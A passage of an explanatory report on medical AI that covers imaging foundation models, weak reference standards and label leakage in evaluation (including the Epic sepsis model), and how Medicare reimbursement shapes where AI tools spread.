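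More recent results support this. *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025), a review of more than 150 studies in radiology, pathology and ophthalmology, concludes that developers can adapt such models with little additional supervision. *USF-MAE* (2025) describes an ultrasound model that learned by filling in hidden patches of images. Once adapted on a fairly small labelled set, it matched a model trained entirely on labelled ultrasound images.

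The saving in labels depends on the task. A model may need no purpose-made training labels for a common finding that radiologists routinely mention, as was the case for CheXzero. *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models* (2025) describes a chest X-ray model that had already trained on millions of images paired with reports. Adding structured labels still significantly improved its recognition of medical lines and tubes, which the researchers had not expected. They also found that a model trained further on as few as 30,000 X-rays from the hospital where it would be used could outperform openly available models. This suggests that a hospital's own unlabelled scans can be more useful for training than a much larger collection from elsewhere.

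These methods reduce the need for labels but don't remove radiology's advantage. A report paired with its scan is already a kind of label, and radiology has millions of such pairs in digital archives. A foundation model can't learn from a slide nobody has scanned or a mole nobody has photographed. Language models can also replace the hand-written rules for reading reports, and the scaling study used GPT for this. That should reduce mistakes over negation, but a finding the radiologist left out of the report will still be missing from the labels.

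### The shortage moves to test data

Wrong labels do much less harm in training than in testing. If 100 X-rays in a test set are labelled "fracture" but 20 of them show no fracture, a perfect tool flags only the 80 real fractures, and its measured sensitivity is 80%. A worse tool that has learned to repeat the labelling software's errors flags all 100 and scores 100%. Developers who test on automatically extracted labels may therefore choose the worse tool.

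Test images also need to come from more than one hospital. Rafferty and Rajan trained seven standard kinds of model on each of four public collections and tested them on the other three. One model trained on *PadChest* (2019), a Spanish collection, had a specificity of 72% on X-rays from the same source but 0.5% on Stanford's X-rays with the same settings, so it flagged almost every Stanford image that lacked the finding. Another model identified which of the four collections an X-ray came from almost without error, presumably from the machine, the processing or the text printed on the image. These were not the large foundation models described above, but the advantage of training on local scans suggests that those models have some of the same weakness.

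For common findings on scans, the bottleneck has largely shifted from training labels to trustworthy test labels. Testing requires far fewer labels, but an expert has to make each one. Rafferty and Rajan stopped at 240 images because their radiologists had no time for more, and they note that chest X-ray collections labelled entirely by experts often contain fewer than 1,000 images. Test sets for rare conditions are the hardest to build. Hernias appear in fewer than 0.5% of the NIH labels, so a team that wanted 100 examples would have to search more than 20,000 X-rays and then have radiologists confirm the hernias.

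## Ground truth: when an AI's answer can be checked

The ground truth for a hernia X-ray is whether the patient has a hernia. When two radiologists confirm that the X-ray shows one, the test set gains a better label, but the label is still their opinion of a picture. It is easy to confuse the label with the ground truth. *The problem with the 'truth'*, an article on AI for endometriosis (a disease in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows outside it), uses "ground truth" for the reference standard by which developers label their data. In this report, a reference standard is a procedure for finding the truth, and it can fail.

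If radiology took the lead in AI because its answers are easy to check, its reference standards should be more accurate than those of other specialties, or at least cost less to apply.

### From a biopsy to a note in the record

Biopsy is the most reliable standard in common use, but researchers can rarely get one for every patient because doctors don't biopsy healthy people just to confirm that they are healthy. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography*, on software for reading breast X-rays in Moscow, describes a common compromise. A case counted as cancer only if laboratory examination of the tissue confirmed it and two radiologists agreed. For benign cases, the radiologists' agreement was enough. The radiologists could also see any biopsies from the following 12 months, so a cancer they both missed would be labeled healthy only if no biopsy found it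 in that time.

Even a tissue sample doesn't give a definitive diagnosis for every disease. Researchers have traditionally used surgery, with or without laboratory examination of the tissue, as the standard for diagnosing endometriosis. *The problem with the ‘truth’* points out that both approaches have known limits and that the gold standard is no longer clear.

Follow-up can settle a diagnosis that the first scan leaves uncertain. Some breaks in the small bones of the wrist don't show on the first X-ray but do show on another about two weeks later. This is strong evidence, but it involves a feedback delay, the time between an AI's output and when anyone can know whether it was right. The delay may be two weeks for a wrist and a year or more for a small spot on the lung, and some patients never return for follow-up.

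When neither biopsy nor follow-up is practical, researchers ask several experts and look for agreement. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Novel AI-Based Software in the Detection of Dental Caries*, four radiologists judged dental X-rays separately, and a more experienced colleague settled their disagreements. The paper describes this as a widely accepted standard when laboratory confirmation isn't feasible. That is reasonable here, because a laboratory could examine a tooth only after a dentist had pulled it.

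Agreement is a weaker standard if the AI's own answers count toward it. *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists*, a commentary on a study of software that reads X-rays of dogs and cats, objects that the study counted the software's opinion toward the majority opinion it used as the right answer. *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy*, a study of software that looks for blood clots in the lungs on CT scans, has a milder version of the problem. The researchers accepted the answer if the software and the original radiology report agreed, and re-read only the scans on which the two differed. This saved a great deal of work, but a clot that both missed counted as a correct negative for both.

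The weakest standard is a single clinician's note written for another purpose, such as a radiology report from which labels are extracted. A psychiatric diagnosis, too, often has no firmer basis than one clinician's judgment.

### How a flawed standard distorts a score

Suppose the wrist company tests its tool on 1,000 X-rays, 100 of them with real fractures. As before, the tool flags 90% of fractures and 5% of healthy wrists. But the company doesn't know which wrists are broken and relies on a panel of three radiologists. The panel recognizes 90 of the 100 fractures and wrongly sees a fracture in 18 of the 900 healthy wrists, so it labels 108 X-rays "fracture". If the tool's mistakes are unrelated to the panel's, it flags 81 of the 90 real fractures on that list and about one of the 18 healthy wrists:

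measured sensitivity = (81 + 1) / 108 ≈ 76%

The tool's true sensitivity is 90%. The distortion grows where fractures are rare. In the clinic with 20 fractures in every 1,000 X-rays, the same panel finds 18 of them and mislabels about 20 healthy wrists as fractured. The tool flags about 16 of the 18 and one of the 20, so its measured sensitivity is 17 out of 38, or roughly 45%. More than half of the panel's "fractures" are healthy wrists, and when the tool correctly leaves one unflagged, the study counts it as a missed fracture.

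Mistakes that the tool shares with the panel raise its score, as they do when a tool repeats the errors of the software that labelled its data. If the tool misses the same ten fractures as the panel, its measured sensitivity can reach 100%.

Tests of real products are also limited because checking every answer takes too much staff time and money. *Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software for Incidental Findings* covers 5,042 CT scans from a London hospital trust. The scans had been taken for other reasons, and software from the company Aidoc searched them for lung clots. It flagged about 93. Radiologists re-read those and a random 107 of the rest, a number the researchers chose because the trust was short of staff and money. To calculate figures for the full set, the researchers assumed that the software was right about every unflagged scan that nobody re-read. Each of the 107 represents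 about 46 unflagged scans, so if the radiologists had found one missed clot among them, the best estimate for the full set would have been about 46 missed clots. Under the researchers' assumption, the count would have been one.

### Two accounts of what makes a task checkable

The AI researcher Jason Wei has proposed a general rule. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, starts from the observation that some answers are much easier to check than to find, as with a sudoku. Others are harder to check than to propose. Anyone can invent a diet in a minute, but it would take years to learn whether it does people good. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, because training consists of many attempts with a correction after each one. The task should meet five conditions:

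- Everyone agrees on what a good answer is.
- Checking an answer takes seconds.
- Many answers can go through the check at once.
- The result of the check closely tracks the real quality of the answer.
- The check can rank answers as better or worse, and not only as right or wrong.

Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed. This is weaker than it looks, because Wei also says that benchmarks that are hard to check tend not to become popular. Researchers have therefore built few tests on which the law might fail. His argument about training is more persuasive, since a model can't learn much from corrections that are slow or wrong.

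The economist Daron Acemoglu draws a similar distinction in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), which argues that AI's effect on productivity will be modest. He calls a task easy to learn if it has a reliable measure of success and a fairly simple link between actions and outcomes. In a hard-to-learn task, the right decision depends heavily on context and there is no objective measure of the outcome. An AI for such a task has to learn largely from what people did in similar cases, including their mistakes.

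Finding a wrist fracture and predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, come out very differently on Wei's conditions.

| Condition | Fracture on an X-ray | Sepsis in the next few hours |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed answer | Mostly: the bone is broken or it isn't, though experts differ over faint breaks | No: several definitions compete |
| Quick check | About a minute for a reader, or two weeks for a doubtful case | Hours to days, while treatment changes the outcome |
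| Many at once | Yes, on stored X-rays, if the company pays the readers | Yes, if software applies a definition to patients' records |
| Check tracks the truth | Fairly well | Poorly: it depends on which patients doctors tested and treated |
| Graded score | Yes, averaged over many X-rays | Yes, but it changes with the time window |

Sepsis labels cost almost nothing to produce, but it is hard to know what they mean. Once somebody has defined sepsis in terms of test results and drug orders, a computer can label hundreds of thousands of hospital stays, whereas labeling X-rays takes a radiologist's time.

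### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems sells electronic patient record software to a large share of American hospitals. In 2018 it released a model that gives each patient a sepsis score between 0 and 100 and updates it several times an hour, so that doctors can start antibiotics sooner. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model was a simple weighted sum of items from the patient's record, and Epic developed it on data from three healthcare organizations.

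Epic reported that its sepsis model had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than chance. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers tested the model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63. Tech Brew (2021) reported that the model was correct only 63% of the time, which is a common misreading. AUC measures how often a model gives a higher risk score to a patient who has the condition than to one who doesn't.

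Much of the disagreement was about how to define sepsis. Epic had counted a patient as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of Medicare and the federal disease-control agency. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had in effect trained the model to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognized. He didn't think Epic's analysis was wrong, but he thought a different definition would be more useful. The model alerted on nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis by the Michigan definition.

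Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, showed how much depends on timing. They calculated the same model's performance three times on 77,582 stays at the same hospital, 3,766 of them with sepsis, counting fewer of the model's scores each time.

| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
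| All scores until the patient went home | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before doctors had also begun to test or treat for it | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

A doctor might suspect sepsis at two o'clock and order a blood culture and antibiotics. The order appears in the record, the model's score rises at twenty past two, and at four the patient's test results meet the formal definition of sepsis. The model is credited with a warning more than an hour and a half ahead, although the doctor already suspected sepsis. Kamran and colleagues call this label leakage. It could have affected many of the sepsis cases, because in 85% of them doctors had started testing or treatment before the patient met the definition. Some of the fall in the table may instead occur because the model has fewer test results early in a stay.

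Results elsewhere were also poor on average. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies covering more than 900,000 cases and found an AUC of 0.65. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, cancer patients and patients with several illnesses, where a good warning would be most valuable.

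However, at MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, emergency patients whose clinicians could see Epic's warnings got antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of the hospital than patients who had usual care. This kind of comparison avoids the question of ground truth because nobody has to decide whether a given alert was right. It measures the software together with the staff who respond to it, so the result may not apply to a hospital where people ignore the alerts.

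Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. The company told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that sepsis has no universally accepted definition and that it had adopted an international consensus definition called Sepsis-3. Each hospital can tune the new model to its own patients. According to Epic, 731 hospitals were using the new version by August 2025, and more than 100 healthcare organizations still had the old one.

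*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems and found that the new version predicted sepsis better than the old one, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. The range fell only slightly, to 0.80 to 0.90, when the study counted only scores from before doctors had acted, so label leakage no longer explains the result. False alarms remain a burden. At an alert level that catches 60% of cases, staff would have to look into 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began in the next 12 hours.

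The reference standard is still weak, as Wong and colleagues acknowledge. Under their version of Sepsis-3, a patient has a suspected infection only if a doctor ordered a culture and gave antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis everybody missed counts as not having it. An alert can also make itself look correct by prompting a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that the definition requires. The team found that recorded sepsis rates did not rise after the new version went live, which suggests this effect was small.

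Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, avoided this problem by studying three Boston-area hospitals where the new version ran silently and doctors never saw its scores. They first scored each stay once, using the patient's highest score from the eight hours before sepsis, or from the whole stay if the patient didn't develop it. This gave an AUC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. When they instead checked each hour whether a high score meant sepsis within the next eight hours, the AUC dropped to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. The hourly figures are closer to a doctor's experience of the alerts, but these hospitals hadn't tuned the model to their own patients, and the tuned versions that Wong and colleagues studied did better on a similar measure.

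The measured performance of sepsis software depends on the chosen definition of sepsis and time window. Hundreds of hospitals still adopted the original model, so AI can be widely deployed even in work where its answers are hard to check.

### How firm is radiology's truth?

Many questions in radiology have a factual answer that could be established, and archived scans can be re-read. In practice, though, the standard for a correct answer is usually other radiologists' readings of the same scan. The two radiologists who checked the labels on public chest X-rays disagreed with each other on about one image in five.

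Pathology diagnoses are firmer than radiology's, but pathology has only ten entries on the FDA's list. If firm ground truth were enough to attract AI, pathology would be ahead of radiology. Radiology offers developers a cheap and fairly good check, on images that are already digital.

Even when an AI's answer can be checked, companies don't always check it under working conditions. In *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology*, Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu (2025) reviewed the public summaries of 717 radiology devices authorized up to June 2024. Companies had tested 33 (5%) prospectively, on patients as they came in rather than on stored scans. They had tested 56 (8%) with a person using the device, although most such devices are meant to work alongside one. Some form of clinical testing had been done for 208 (29%), and only six devices had all three kinds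 of testing.

Those percentages probably understate the testing somewhat, because the summaries vary in detail and may omit studies. The 717 devices also include scanner functions such as noise removal, which give no diagnosis to check. Still, most of the evidence behind radiology's cleared AI comes from old scans with known answers, and it covers the software alone more often than doctors using it.

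### Reports with no single right answer

The wrist tool answers one yes-or-no question. Newer products draft the radiologist's report, and two good radiologists can describe the same scan with different wording and emphasis and both be right. A draft can also be wrong in ways that a yes-or-no test doesn't cover. It may mention a harmless cyst but omit the tumor beside it, or describe a nodule correctly but wrongly add that it has grown since last year.

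Some of these products are already on the market. Imaging Technology News' *HOPPR Launches Presto to Help Simplify Draft Reporting in Radiology Workflows* (2026) describes a tool that collects findings from whichever AI models a practice has chosen and puts them into the radiologist's own report template. Others aim to draft the text from the image itself. In June 2026 Aidoc announced that the FDA had granted Breakthrough Device Designation to its software for drafting chest X-ray reports, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). The designation is meant to speed up review of a promising device, but it isn't permission to sell it.

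Harrison.ai received the same designation in November for software that drafts a report from the current scan, earlier scans and the patient's history. Its press release, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), states that the FDA has not cleared the product. In the early results it reports, radiologists who saw a draft finished their reports in 49% less time, and across 14 kinds of urgent finding, the drafts contained on average 63% of the abnormalities that a radiologist working without AI had missed.

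Harrison.ai made the drafts checkable by reducing them to a list of 14 findings, each present or absent. This is a sensible start, but it leaves out everything else in the report, and the release gives no figure for errors that the drafts introduced. The 49% time saving could come from less typing, which does no harm, or from less time looking at the scan, which would make the radiologist a weaker check on the draft. The company stresses that the radiologist reviews, edits and approves every report, which makes that review the main safeguard against a bad draft.

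### An answer key for yesterday's patients

Wei notes that people can make a task easier to check by doing some of the work in advance, as a teacher does by writing an answer key. A labelled test set works the same way. Once three radiologists have spent weeks agreeing on labels for 1,000 X-rays, a computer can mark any new version of the wrist tool in seconds. Finding fractures in the test set is then an almost ideal task by Wei's conditions.

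The answer key covers only those 1,000 X-rays. When a new child is X-rayed, nobody has written down the answer, so checking the tool's output means redoing the work the hospital bought it to help with. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist who directs Stanford's center for AI in medical imaging, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection and triage software can slow radiologists down because they have to work out which of its findings are false.

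False alarms are easier to find than missed fractures. Of 1,000 wrists, 100 of them fractured, the tool flags 135, and a doctor who looks at each of those will discover most of the 45 false alarms. The ten fractures it missed are among the other 865 X-rays. A radiologist who reads one X-ray a minute at $250 an hour would need more than 14 hours to check them all. That would cost about $3,600, or $360 for each missed fracture, and the radiologist would still overlook the ones that don't show on the image. A hospital might do this once, before it starts using the tool, but is unlikely to do it every week.

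Some sepsis alerts cannot be checked, however much money is spent. When an alert leads a doctor to give antibiotics and the patient stays well, nobody can find out whether the alert was false or the treatment worked.

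## Reimbursement: how money reaches an AI tool

A hospital pays for the wrist tool whether or not anyone checks its answers, and it has to recover the money. Suppose the company charges $30,000 a year and the hospital runs the tool on 10,000 X-rays in that time, so the tool costs $3 per X-ray. The hospital can cover that $3 in five ways, which reward different things.

With a separate fee, an insurer pays each time the hospital uses the tool. If the fee is $10, the hospital gains $7 on every X-ray, even when the flag is wrong or nobody looks at it.

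Medicare normally pays a hospital one fixed amount for an inpatient stay, based on the diagnosis and treatment, so anything else the hospital buys comes out of that amount. For some expensive new technologies, Medicare adds a supplement to this payment for two or three years.

The cost of an AI tool can also be included in the price of a scan or a scanner. Suppose noise-removing software shortens an MRI scan from 30 minutes to 20, so one machine can do 24 scans in an eight-hour day instead of 16. The American College of Radiology lists Medicare's 2026 hospital rate for one group of scans without contrast dye as $243.77. At that rate, a hospital with enough patients and staff would bring in about $1,950 more a day from the eight extra scans, without billing separately for AI.

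Savings in staff time are harder to turn into money. At $250 an hour, $30,000 buys 120 hours of a radiologist's time, or 43 seconds for each of the 10,000 X-rays. An X-ray takes about a minute to read, so the tool would have to remove nearly three quarters of the work to pay for itself. For a CT scan that takes ten minutes to read, saving 43 seconds would remove only 7% of the work. Even if the tool saves enough time, the hospital gains only if the radiologist uses that time to read something else or works fewer paid hours.

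Finally, the patient can pay. RadNet, a chain of imaging centers, has charged women about $40 for an additional AI review of their mammograms. A company that sells this way doesn't have to persuade an insurer, but it reaches only people who can afford the charge.

### Mammography software: the fee came before the evidence

Computer-aided detection, or CAD, was the first software of this kind that American radiologists used widely. It marked suspicious spots on a mammogram for the radiologist to recheck. The FDA approved the first system in 1998, and Medicare began paying extra for its use a few years later. *Short-Term Outcomes of Screening Mammography Using Computer-Aided Detection* (Fenton, Xing and colleagues, 2013) found that the share of Medicare patients' mammograms that used CAD rose from 3.6% in 2001 to 60.5% in 2006.

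*Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton, Taplin and colleagues, 2007) studied CAD in ordinary practice, comparing breast imaging centers before and after they adopted it with centers that never did. At the centers that adopted it, radiologists correctly cleared 87.2% of healthy women, down from 90.2%, and the biopsy rate rose by about a fifth, with no clear gain in cancers detected.

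The largest comparison came in 2015, when most American mammography centers already had the software. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, by Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, compared 495,818 mammograms that radiologists read with CAD and 129,807 that they read without it. The records came from 66 centers between 2003 and 2009, and the team used cancer registries to identify which women had cancer within a year.

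| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers that radiologists caught (sensitivity) | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.1 | 4.1 |

The study did not assign women at random, so centers with CAD might have differed from the others in ways that hid a benefit. But 107 of the radiologists had read mammograms both with and without CAD, and they caught fewer cancers when they used it. They may have trusted the software when it marked nothing.

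Medicare and other insurers paid separately for computer-aided detection (CAD) for about 15 years, until new billing codes folded it into the price of the mammogram in 2017. The separate fee almost certainly sped up CAD's spread, given how quickly use rose after the payments began. Radiologists also had other reasons to want a second look, such as the fear of being sued over a missed cancer, and the studies can't separate the effects of these reasons from the effect of the fee.

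CAD's record is a poor guide to the accuracy of current AI, which learns from far more examples. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (2023), Lång, Josefsson and colleagues used AI to decide whether each of about 40,000 women's mammograms needed one reader or two. A similar number of women had the usual two readings. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group and found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.1 in the other group. A Swedish clinic can pay for the software out of the money saved on readings. An American clinic usually has one radiologist read each mammogram, so it has no second reading to cut and is more likely to want a fee for using AI.

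### Stroke alerts and the add-on that expires

In 2020 CMS approved the first hospital add-on for AI software, for the stroke-alert program whose De Novo grant had opened that FDA category. A hospital could receive up to $1,040 per patient. Health Policy Alternatives' *Fiscal Year 2027 Medicare Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026), a consultancy's summary of Medicare's rules, explains how such payments work. Medicare pays the smaller of two amounts:

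- 65% of what the technology costs the hospital
- 65% of the amount by which the cost of the patient's stay exceeds Medicare's normal payment for it

The $1,040 limit was 65% of an estimated cost of $1,600. Suppose Medicare's normal payment for a stroke patient is $20,000 and the stay costs the hospital $21,000, including the software. The hospital gets an extra $650, which is 65% of the $1,000 shortfall and below the limit. If the stay had cost $19,500, the hospital would get nothing extra.

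The cost per patient is also hard to define when a hospital pays by subscription. A $25,000 annual subscription costs $1,000 per patient in a hospital with 25 eligible patients and $100 in one with 250. An add-on payment based on one national estimate overpays the hospital with more eligible patients and may underpay the other.

Add-ons end once Medicare has enough data to include the technology in its normal fixed payment for a stay, usually after two or three years. A hospital must then pay for the software from that payment or stop using it. For fiscal year 2027, CMS proposed to end the add-on for Ceribell's monitor, which looks for prolonged seizures in brain waves.

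The add-on payment probably helped stroke software spread, but it can't have been the reason companies built the software. The FDA opened the category in 2018, more than two years before the first payment, and most later clearances were for software that flags other findings. Hospitals that remove clots from the brain earn far more from the procedure than from the alert, so software that brings in suitable patients sooner can pay for itself without the add-on.

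Until recently, some AI companies had an easier way to get a Medicare add-on payment. Normally a technology must be new, expensive relative to Medicare's payment, and a substantial improvement in diagnosis or treatment for Medicare patients. CMS judges that improvement itself rather than relying on the FDA's finding that a device is safe and effective. Devices in the FDA's Breakthrough program could skip the improvement requirement. According to Health Policy Alternatives, CMS has repealed this alternative starting with applications for fiscal year 2028, with exceptions for some technologies already in the process. Of the 32 add-ons that CMS newly approved for technologies of all kinds for fiscal year 2027, 16 came through the easier pathways, which also covered certain antimicrobial drugs.

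A company with a Breakthrough designation for report-drafting software will generally need evidence that the software improves patient outcomes before Medicare makes an add-on payment for it. The FDA asks less of most AI devices, since a 510(k) clearance requires only substantial equivalence to an existing device. *CMS to Reimburse AI Triage Solution Built on CT Diagnostic Foundation Model* (Imaging Technology News, August 2026) carried Aidoc's announcement of an add-on payment for software that checks CT scans of the body for a broad set of urgent findings. The first add-on payment for AI software was for a tool that detects only one kind of stroke.

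### Diabetic eye screening: a good trial and few users

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, long before the patient notices. Doctors recommend regular eye examinations, but many patients never go to the specialist. IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, was designed to screen patients in an ordinary doctor's office. A staff member photographs both eyes, and the software reports whether the patient needs to see an eye specialist. The software is autonomous AI because no doctor reviews the images before it reports a result.

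Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal Trial of an Autonomous AI-Based Diagnostic System*, tested the diagnostic software on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Office staff photographed the patients' eyes after brief training. An independent center provided the reference standard by grading more extensive photographs of the same eyes, taken by experienced photographers. The software reached 87% sensitivity and 91% specificity, exceeding the minimum targets of 85% and 82.5% that the researchers had set in advance. It gave a result for 96% of the patients.

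This was stronger evidence than most radiology AI has. Only 5% of the radiology devices that Sivakumar and colleagues reviewed had been tested prospectively. The FDA granted the company's De Novo request in April 2018, and the service got its own permanent billing code in January 2021.

Few patients have had the AI test for diabetic eye disease. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims*, searched 11 billion claims from January 2018 to June 2023. Only two uses of AI, assessing coronary artery disease and screening for diabetic eye disease, had more than 10,000 claims. The eye test had about 15,000, while about 38 million people in the United States have diabetes.

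The price helps to explain why. Medicare has paid a doctor's office roughly $45 for the test. Suppose the company charges the office $25 per test and the camera costs $15,000. The remaining $20 would pay off the camera after 750 tests, not counting staff time. A practice with 300 diabetic patients would need two and a half years, even if every patient took the test each year. A large clinic could pay it off in a few months, so the same national fee can be enough for a large clinic but too low for a small practice.

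Patients might benefit considerably if more offices bought the AI test. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to an AI test during their clinic visit or a referral to an eye specialist. All 81 in the AI group completed the examination within six months, compared with 18 of the 83 who got a referral. But when a patient keeps their sight, the savings go to the patient and the insurer, and the office that bought the camera gets none of them.

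### Coronary plaque: the analysis pays more than the scan

Coronary plaque software uses a CT scan of the heart to measure the fatty and calcified deposits in its artery walls. The hospital has already taken the scan, so the analysis requires no new scanner or extra visit. In 2026 Medicare pays hospital outpatient departments $950.50 for the analysis, according to the American College of Cardiology's summary, *Highlights From the 2026 Hospital OPPS Final Rule*.

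In the same year, Medicare pays $179.20, $356.43 and $800.90 for scans in its three contrast-dye groups, according to the ACR. A hospital therefore receives more for the software's analysis than for any of these scans. If the company charged $700 per analysis, a hospital that ordered 100 would keep about $25,000.

Diagnostic Imaging's *Where We Are Seeing Traction with AI Reimbursement for Quantitative Algorithms* (2026) reports radiologist Lauren Nicola's view that quantitative software, which produces measurements, is gaining ground in Medicare's outpatient payments. This is probably because a measurement looks like a new service. Radiologists don't normally calculate the volume of plaque in every artery, so an insurer can see what it is paying for. Software that flags a fracture helps with a reading the insurer already pays for, so a separate fee would partly pay twice for the same work.

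The volume can be checked against a measurement from a small ultrasound probe inside the artery. It takes years to find out whether patients who have the analysis suffer fewer heart attacks, and a hospital receives its $950.50 long before then.

The claims data also suggest that price affects use. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, three quarters of the billed uses of AI were for software that estimates blood flow from a CT scan of the heart. Medicare began paying hospitals separately for that service in 2018, at about $1,450. But the study found fewer than one billed use of any AI service per 1,000 insured adults over six years, so even a high price doesn't guarantee wide use. The heart software also had a head start and trial evidence, which could also explain its large share, and nobody has compared it with a similar tool that Medicare paid less for.

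### Medicare creates a category for software

Medicare's outpatient system groups services that need similar resources and pays one rate for each group. This suits an X-ray, which takes a certain amount of technician and machine time. Ropes & Gray's *CMS Issues Proposed Calendar Year 2027 Payment Rules* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reports CMS's view that the system doesn't fit services whose value comes from algorithms and whose costs barely rise with use. A hospital with a $30,000 software subscription pays $300 per patient if it uses the software on 100 patients, but $30 if it uses it on 1,000. A rate of $300 would cover the hospital's cost in the first case and pay ten times its cost in the second.

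In July 2026 CMS proposed a temporary answer and a new name for the category, "Software as a Medical Service". Becker's Payer Issues' *CMS floats new Medicare payment category for AI diagnostic software* calls it the agency's first attempt at a standard payment structure for clinical software. Auble (2026), a law student who co-wrote a briefing for the law firm Reed Smith, sets out the details:

- CMS would place 36 billing codes in the category.
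- It would move 21 of them from their ordinary groups into "new technology" groups, which are price bands for services without much claims history. Their rates would stay close to those of 2026.
- Ten codes for software that analyzes laboratory results would leave the laboratory fee schedule and join the same system.
- A new marker on claims would let CMS track how often hospitals use such software.
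- Codes that Medicare doesn't pay for separately would stay unpaid.

The laboratory change could affect specialties other than radiology. CMS reasons that the software's analysis is the service, whether it analyzes a scan or a blood test, and that the analysis doesn't need a certified laboratory. A company that develops software for laboratory data would then face much the same payment rules as one that develops it for scans.

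CMS also asked whether it should cut the payment when a hospital bills for several software services at once. Suppose a hospital bills for a blood-flow analysis and a plaque analysis of the same heart scan, at $950.50 each. Medicare would pay $1,901 without a discount, or about $1,426 if it halved the second payment, as it does for many procedures done together. Without a discount, hospitals have a financial reason to run every program that can read the scan.

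Discoveries in Health Policy's *The 2027 OPPS Proposed Rule* (2026), a policy blog analysis, notes that a per-click fee, charged for each use of the software, can look like a cost, a royalty or an incentive to use it more. Auble advises hospitals and developers to be careful with such contracts because CMS has raised concerns about fraud and abuse.

CMS issued the final rule on November 3. It softened the policies that hospitals had opposed most but kept them largely intact, according to Muoio (2026) of Fierce Healthcare. *Trump's roadmap to paying for medical AI* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that Medicare recognized software as a medical service in a payment rule that month, but that officials still don't know how to value some AI services and are asking the industry for advice. Medicare still has no lasting method for setting prices in this new category.

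The American Medical Association's 2027 code set adds 299 codes, ten of them for AI (Twenter, 2026, *AMA releases CPT 2027 code set with 299 new codes*). Insurers still have to decide whether to pay for them.

### Paying for results

Bettelheim describes an eight-page CMS roadmap from November that proposes outcome-based payments for AI in chronic disease management, prevention, screening and lifestyle coaching. It calls for AI to be "better than today" in safety and effectiveness, a lower bar than being free of error, and would allow AI more autonomy as evidence accumulates.

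CMS is already testing outcome payments in a pilot called ACCESS, which covers technology-supported care of chronic illness. Companies receive regular payments but get the full amount only if patients reach measurable health goals, according to Discoveries in Health Policy. If a company's AI coached 1,000 people with high blood pressure, a separate fee would pay the company for each message or session, while an outcome payment would be reduced if too few patients lowered their blood pressure.

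Paying for outcomes removes the incentive to run software that does nothing. Mammography CAD would have found it hard to earn its fee under such a rule. This kind of payment also needs an outcome that can be measured cheaply and soon, such as blood pressure. An early warning for sepsis would be far harder to pay for this way, for the same reason that it is hard to test. Outcome payments may therefore move AI out of radiology departments, but they are likely to move it first to other conditions whose outcomes are easy to measure.

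The pilot can also reward companies for choosing patients who would have improved anyway, so the result depends on how CMS selects and compares them. Bettelheim also warns that Medicare may keep paying for services at rates that assume a doctor's labor, even after AI has made them much quicker.

Hospitals often get a better return from AI that isn't used for diagnosis. Bettelheim cites the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, which found that narrow payment rules have led health systems to favor AI for administrative tasks, where the financial benefit is more reliable.

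### Does payment explain radiology's lead?

If separate fees had drawn companies into radiology, most radiology AI products should have one. Medicare's new category is the closest thing to an official list of software with its own code in hospital outpatient care. It has 36 codes, and Medicare doesn't pay separately for all of them. Alshahrani counted 1,195 different authorized AI devices. Even if each code covered ten competing products, which is a generous assumption, only 360 devices would have a code, less than a third of the total.

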